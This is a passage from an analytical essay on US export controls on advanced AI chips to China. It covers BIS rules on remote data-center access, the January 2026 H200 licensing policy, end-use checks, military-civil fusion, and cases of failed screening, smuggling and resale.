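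In the introduction to the rule, BIS defended the revisions by saying that China wanted to use advanced chips to train and run AI models that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. BIS did not name military-civil fusion in this argument. It gave AI a larger place than in 2022, when it had discussed AI alongside supercomputers and nuclear modeling.

BIS had received 43 sets of public comments on the 2022 rule. One commenter wanted longer notice before such rules took effect, but BIS answered that six months' warning would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts and acquire key chipmaking machines. A member of Congress passed on a warning that foreign suppliers, some of them Chinese, would fill the gap left by American companies. BIS said it shared the concern about putting American companies at a disadvantage. The same concern had led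 it to drop items from its list in 2007, but this time it widened the controls and promised to keep them as focused as possible.

In December 2024, BIS targeted the memory and machinery China would need to make its own AI chips. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) lists eight new and eight revised entries on the control list. They cover chipmaking equipment, related software and technology, and high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips that feed data to a processor very quickly. Without this memory, an AI processor is idle much of the time. BIS put it in entry 3A090 alongside the processors.

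BIS also wrote two more foreign direct product rules. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024), the measures aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and hinder its effort to build its own chip industry. BIS cited military-civil fusion as a reason for the Entity List additions it announced the same day, but these aims do not depend on fusion, since the army could also buy openly from a stronger domestic industry.

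In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses to export advanced chips almost anywhere in the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and exporters wondered whether the older headquarters requirement still applied. BIS (2026) issued guidance on May 31, 2026, saying that it did, because it predated the Diffusion Rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) notes that the requirement applies wherever the subsidiary is located.

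### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could still train a model on them by renting access to a data center abroad. BIS said in a 2009 opinion, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), US controls therefore did not stop a data center from giving remote access to customers in places where it could not ship the chips.

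BIS narrowed this opening with an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license when a seller knows that advanced chips will go to a data center anywhere in the world that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China or the other places the headquarters requirement covers. Officials review these applications case by case.

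Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000, or about 2,400 A100s at 4,992 each. The control does not apply if the Norwegian operator gives its Chinese customer access to 1,000 A100s, with a combined TPP of 4,992,000, but it does apply at 2,500, which total 12,480,000. The operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips between two sites that it runs as a single network, because BIS adds linked data centers together.

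The rule also covers changes of use. For example, an operator that buys chips for Norwegian customers and later rents them to a Chinese one must itself get a license if the rental takes it over the threshold, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centers that already provided this much computing power to such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

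BIS also extended the license requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it said present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt in these countries if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and made it harder for chip designers in certain countries to show that the advanced chips they order from foreign factories fall outside the strictest controls.

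In a press release, BIS (2026) said that it wanted the remote-access control to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. It added that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. The rule's background section lists what an adversary might do with models trained on such computing power, including developing weapons of mass destruction, conducting cyber-espionage and spreading "weaponized disinformation". Neither the press release nor the rule's summary mentions military-civil fusion. Even so, the control treats every company headquartered in China alike, whether or not it has military customers.

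The license requirement makes one distinction by use, exempting commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what each customer sees. BIS says that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese retailer may therefore rent far more than 12,000,000 TPP abroad to recommend shoes, but the data center it rents from needs a license before the retailer can use that much to train a general AI model.

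This exemption would be reckless if the Chinese army could take over any computing power that a Chinese company controls. It is easier to defend for rented chips than for exported ones because the processors stay in Norway, where Chinese officials cannot requisition them and the operator can cut off a customer who breaks the terms. But the exemption also depends on someone being able to tell a recommender system from other AI work on the same chips. BIS said in 2022 that military-civil fusion had made this kind of judgment about end use more difficult.

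## Does fusion make end-use checks unworkable?

BIS's own claim about military-civil fusion is fairly modest: the policy makes end uses harder to tell apart. Some officials and lawmakers go further and conclude that checking how Chinese buyers use American goods cannot work. Their argument has five steps:

1. A civilian buyer in China may pass American goods to the army, or the state may force it to.
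2. An inspector sees one place at one time.
3. A chip can do civilian and military work without leaving a visible trace.
4. The Chinese government decides whether inspectors may visit at all.
5. The only safe policy is therefore to refuse certain items to the whole country.

Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state in the first Trump administration, argued in speeches that if anyone in China can get a technology and officials there think the army could use it, the army will have it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee applied similar reasoning to licensing in a December 2023 report on BIS. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), the committee objected that BIS approved most requests to send controlled technology to Chinese companies, including listed ones, even though the companies were likely to break their promises not to share it with the defense sector.

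Gregory Allen of CSIS analyzed the October 2022 chip controls in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022). In his reading, Washington applied them to the whole country because it had decided that if it could not supply Chinese companies without also supplying the Chinese military, it would supply neither.

### Which steps need fusion

Suppose an internet company in Hangzhou gets a license to import 1,000 AI chips for a shopping site. A US officer visits, counts the chips and matches the serial numbers to the license. The officer knows that the chips are in the right building, but not what they have been used for. A missile institute could have rented them over the network, and the racks would look the same. An inspector checking the chip tester in Wuxi could at least see which circuits were on the bench.

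Fusion does not cause this difficulty. An officer would also face it in a Russian data center, or in one run by a careless operator in a friendly country. Beijing's control over visits is also older than the policy, since US teams were complaining about access a decade before fusion became national strategy in 2014.

Fusion matters mainly because it makes buyers more likely to share what they import, as more civilian companies take on military customers and so have a reason to share. Such a company may rent chips to the army for money without any order from the state. The state could also order companies to give up their chips, but its power to compel them comes from laws and political pressure that would exist without fusion.

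Fusion may make diversion more likely, but diversion is hard to detect because of the chips themselves and Beijing's veto over visits. The case for a ban also depends on whether the remaining risk outweighs the lost trade and whether a ban would keep the chips out.

### The case for telling buyers apart

Kania and Laskai dispute the premise about buyers in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), arguing that American officials often treat fusion as an accomplished fact when it is still an ambition. Private companies still face obstacles to defense work, and the state relies heavily on incentives to recruit them. If Kania and Laskai are right, Chinese companies differ in ways that a licensing officer can investigate, as BIS assumed when it told exporters to ask what each customer does.

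Broad denial also gives up sales and leverage. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued that selling to China would preserve American leadership and keep Chinese customers reliant on American technology, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). A country that already refuses all sales cannot threaten to cut off supply. But Huang's argument is weakened by Beijing's desire to avoid such reliance and its restrictions on imports of the chips he wanted to sell.

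China's foreign ministry replies that combining civil and military development is common internationally, including in the United States, and that Washington stretches the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies. BIS conceded part of this point in April 2020, when it wrote that many governments align the two sectors. But the ministry's reply does not address verification. American exporters want to know where their goods are, and since 2007 Chinese companies have needed a government ministry's permission to answer US investigators.

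### Who supplies AI to the Chinese army

The best evidence on how far fusion has progressed in AI comes from procurement notices. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied 2,857 notices of AI-related defense contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024. They counted 1,560 organizations that had won at least one contract, then looked more closely at the 338 that had won two or more.

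State-owned defense groups and research institutes were among the leading winners. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 were classified as nontraditional vendors, companies that reported no state ownership, and about two-thirds of those were founded after 2010. This is evidence against the view that fusion exists mostly on paper. It also weakens screening by list, because a small, new company may win an army contract long before US officials know about it.

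The study offers less support for the claim that any civilian buyer is effectively a military one. Because it began with contract winners, it cannot show what share of Chinese AI companies do no military work. A contract to supply software is also not evidence that the supplier passed on imported chips. The researchers identified these companies from public documents, which suggests that officials could identify many military suppliers without a site visit, though this method would miss companies with secret contracts.

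### The record of checks

On October 7, 2022, the day it issued the chip controls, BIS tried to weaken Beijing's veto. Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls on Semiconductor and Supercomputer Items* (2022) describes a second rule issued that day, which added 31 Chinese organizations to the Unverified List of parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm. Exporters can no longer use license exceptions to supply a listed party. For sales that need no license, they must first get a signed statement from the party agreeing to cooperate with checks.

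The same rule made a host government's "sustained lack of cooperation" a possible ground for moving a company from the Unverified List to the Entity List. Under a BIS policy memorandum, if a government prevents a check for 60 days after BIS requests it, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a check, it starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List. A company can therefore be listed because its government refuses a check, even if the company itself would admit the inspectors.

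China let checks go ahead. In December 2022, BIS removed about 25 Chinese organizations from the Unverified List after completing checks with help from China's commerce ministry. That same month, it moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List because Moscow was still blocking visits. BIS removed another 27 Chinese organizations from the Unverified List in August 2023, shortly before Commerce Secretary Raimondo visited Beijing.

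China eventually allowed end-use checks despite its fusion policy, while Russia refused them without having a comparable policy. Access evidently depends on what a government stands to lose. But these checks established only that BIS could confirm the companies were legitimate recipients, and they could not rule out later diversion.

The threat behind the policy may also have weakened. In July 2026, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that Commerce had added no Chinese company to an export control list since the previous October, the longest such gap in more than a decade. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that the department had held off listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Chinese officials presumably take this into account when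 deciding whether to admit inspectors.

Even with full cooperation, checks would cover very little trade. According to findings in a bill before the U.S. Congress, BIS's export control officers carried out over 1,400 end-use checks in 60 countries in fiscal 2024, and the bureau processed more than 45,000 license applications that year. The bureau had 11 such officers abroad in 2025. The Commerce Department's inspector general reported in June 2026 that officers verify, after shipment, less than 1 percent of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year (Commerce Department OIG, 2026).

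The inspector general also mentioned fusion, but as a reason end-use checks matter. BIS had changed its rules to counter fusion, so it needed to know whether buyers were obeying them.

Some of the failures in end-use checks originate in Washington. In a May 2026 audit concerning Russia and Belarus, the Commerce Department OIG (2026) found that BIS specialists did not always open an investigative lead after an unfavorable check, or complete enforcement action when a check left a buyer unverified. It also found that BIS had not documented its process for checks. More staff and better procedures could fix these problems without any change in Chinese policy. An August 2025 law requires BIS to report to Congress every year on end-use checks and on certain license applications involving listed parties, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing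 Information to Congress* (2025).

### The H200 rule of January 2026

In January 2026, BIS went back to judging individual buyers for some of the chips it had been refusing to the whole country. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and less powerful chips, if the exporter meets these conditions:

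- The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and it must already be on sale in the United States.
- Total exports of the product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the computing power shipped in that product to customers for use in the United States. Exports must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test samples from every shipment there, to confirm that the chips perform as the application describes.
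- The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for a military end use or end user, and that no such user or Entity List party will get remote access to them.
- The buyer must screen its own customers. The exporter must describe those procedures and the site's physical security to BIS, and name any intended remote users from China and seven other places.

Nvidia's published speed for the H200 at 8 bits gives it a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 limit that applied to the A100. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers, it could send up to 300,000 to China. The easier review covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States, where they incur a 25 percent tariff, before going to China.

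The rule covers remote access. For example, a cloud company that buys H200s may not rent them to a listed institute or transfer a model trained on them to an undisclosed user without permission from BIS. But the laboratory that tests the chips has no way to check the buyer, and BIS learns about the buyer largely from the exporter, which often has to rely on what the buyer says. BIS promises to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate, but does not commit to site visits.

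BIS does not mention military-civil fusion in the rule or explain why the problem it described in 2022 had become manageable. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". That is a case for accepting some risk, but it does not answer the fusion argument. The volume cap comes closer, because it would limit the damage even if every exported chip ended up with the army.

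Members of Congress were not persuaded. At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing that month, they and expert witnesses warned that more access to American chips could greatly advance China's military ambitions, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

### Many licenses, few deliveries

By May 2026, Commerce had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but none had received any of the chips. Kessler told Congress on July 14 that shipments had begun and were "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

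By then, the main obstacle was the Chinese government. Reuters reported in *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) that ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 of the chips in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China was approving imports case by case and that most of each company's US-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

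Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter ending October 25, then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. If all 600,000 came from that quarter's sales, the price would have been an implausibly low $4,000 a chip, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of that stock as sold or the estimate is too high.

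On November 19, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records for December 2025 through May 2026. Companies had asked to ship more than 3.4 million chips to China, and Commerce had approved 879,868. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies, all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, account for 31 percent of the approved chips.

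Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it astonishing that over 30 percent of the chips "sent to China" had gone to such companies. However, the entries in the records are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so they do not show that the chips were sent. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) adds that the Pentagon put some of the buyers on its list only after Commerce had approved their licenses.

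Still, the Pentagon and Commerce seem to disagree about these companies. Under the law behind the Pentagon's list, military companies include "military-civil fusion contributors", whereas Commerce could license H200s only for buyers that were not military end users. A company can meet the Pentagon's definition without being a military end user under Commerce's. But if the Pentagon is right about Tencent, Commerce should at least have to explain why it trusts Tencent with 150,000 chips.

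### Failed screening, smuggling and resale

In November, a New York Times investigation found licensed buyers that should have been easy to question. Times of AI's summary, *NYT* (2026), identifies New Matrix, a Beijing company with an empty office and ties to the blacklisted firm Wise Road. Commerce had cleared New Matrix to assemble H200 servers. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that the investigation found two such companies with links to sanctioned military suppliers.

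This was a failure of screening. An officer who visited before the license was granted would have found the empty office, so the case is weak evidence that checks cannot work. It does show that a certification cannot replace a check. Haste may have contributed to the failure. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

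Smuggling instead tests the countrywide ban. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. If it did, the chips reached China despite the ban. Beijing's veto would not have stopped inspectors from visiting the company's sites in Malaysia, and a smuggler needs only a buyer willing to pay, whether or not China has a fusion policy.

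The case closest to transfer through fusion involves Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which researches military aircraft, missiles and satellites and has been on the Entity List since 2001. In October 2026 it bought two H200s for its management school from a Chinese reseller, for 874,700 yuan. AsiaOne also describes five contracts under which the university rented computing power from Chinese companies that year. One, for simulating structures and fluid flow, required at least 24 A100s.

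The origin of the chips is unclear. Two of the rental contracts, for servers with eight H200s each, date from January, months before the first licensed deliveries. Unless the servers were abroad, those chips probably entered China without a license. The A100s could have been imported legally before the 2022 controls, but a Chinese company was now renting them to a customer that an American supplier would have needed a license to serve.

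In this case, civilian companies supplied American computing power to a military-linked institution, and inspectors visiting their data centers might well have missed it. But the companies charged ordinary fees, and there is no sign that the state ordered them to provide the service. The purchase of the two H200s became known because the university had posted the record on its website.
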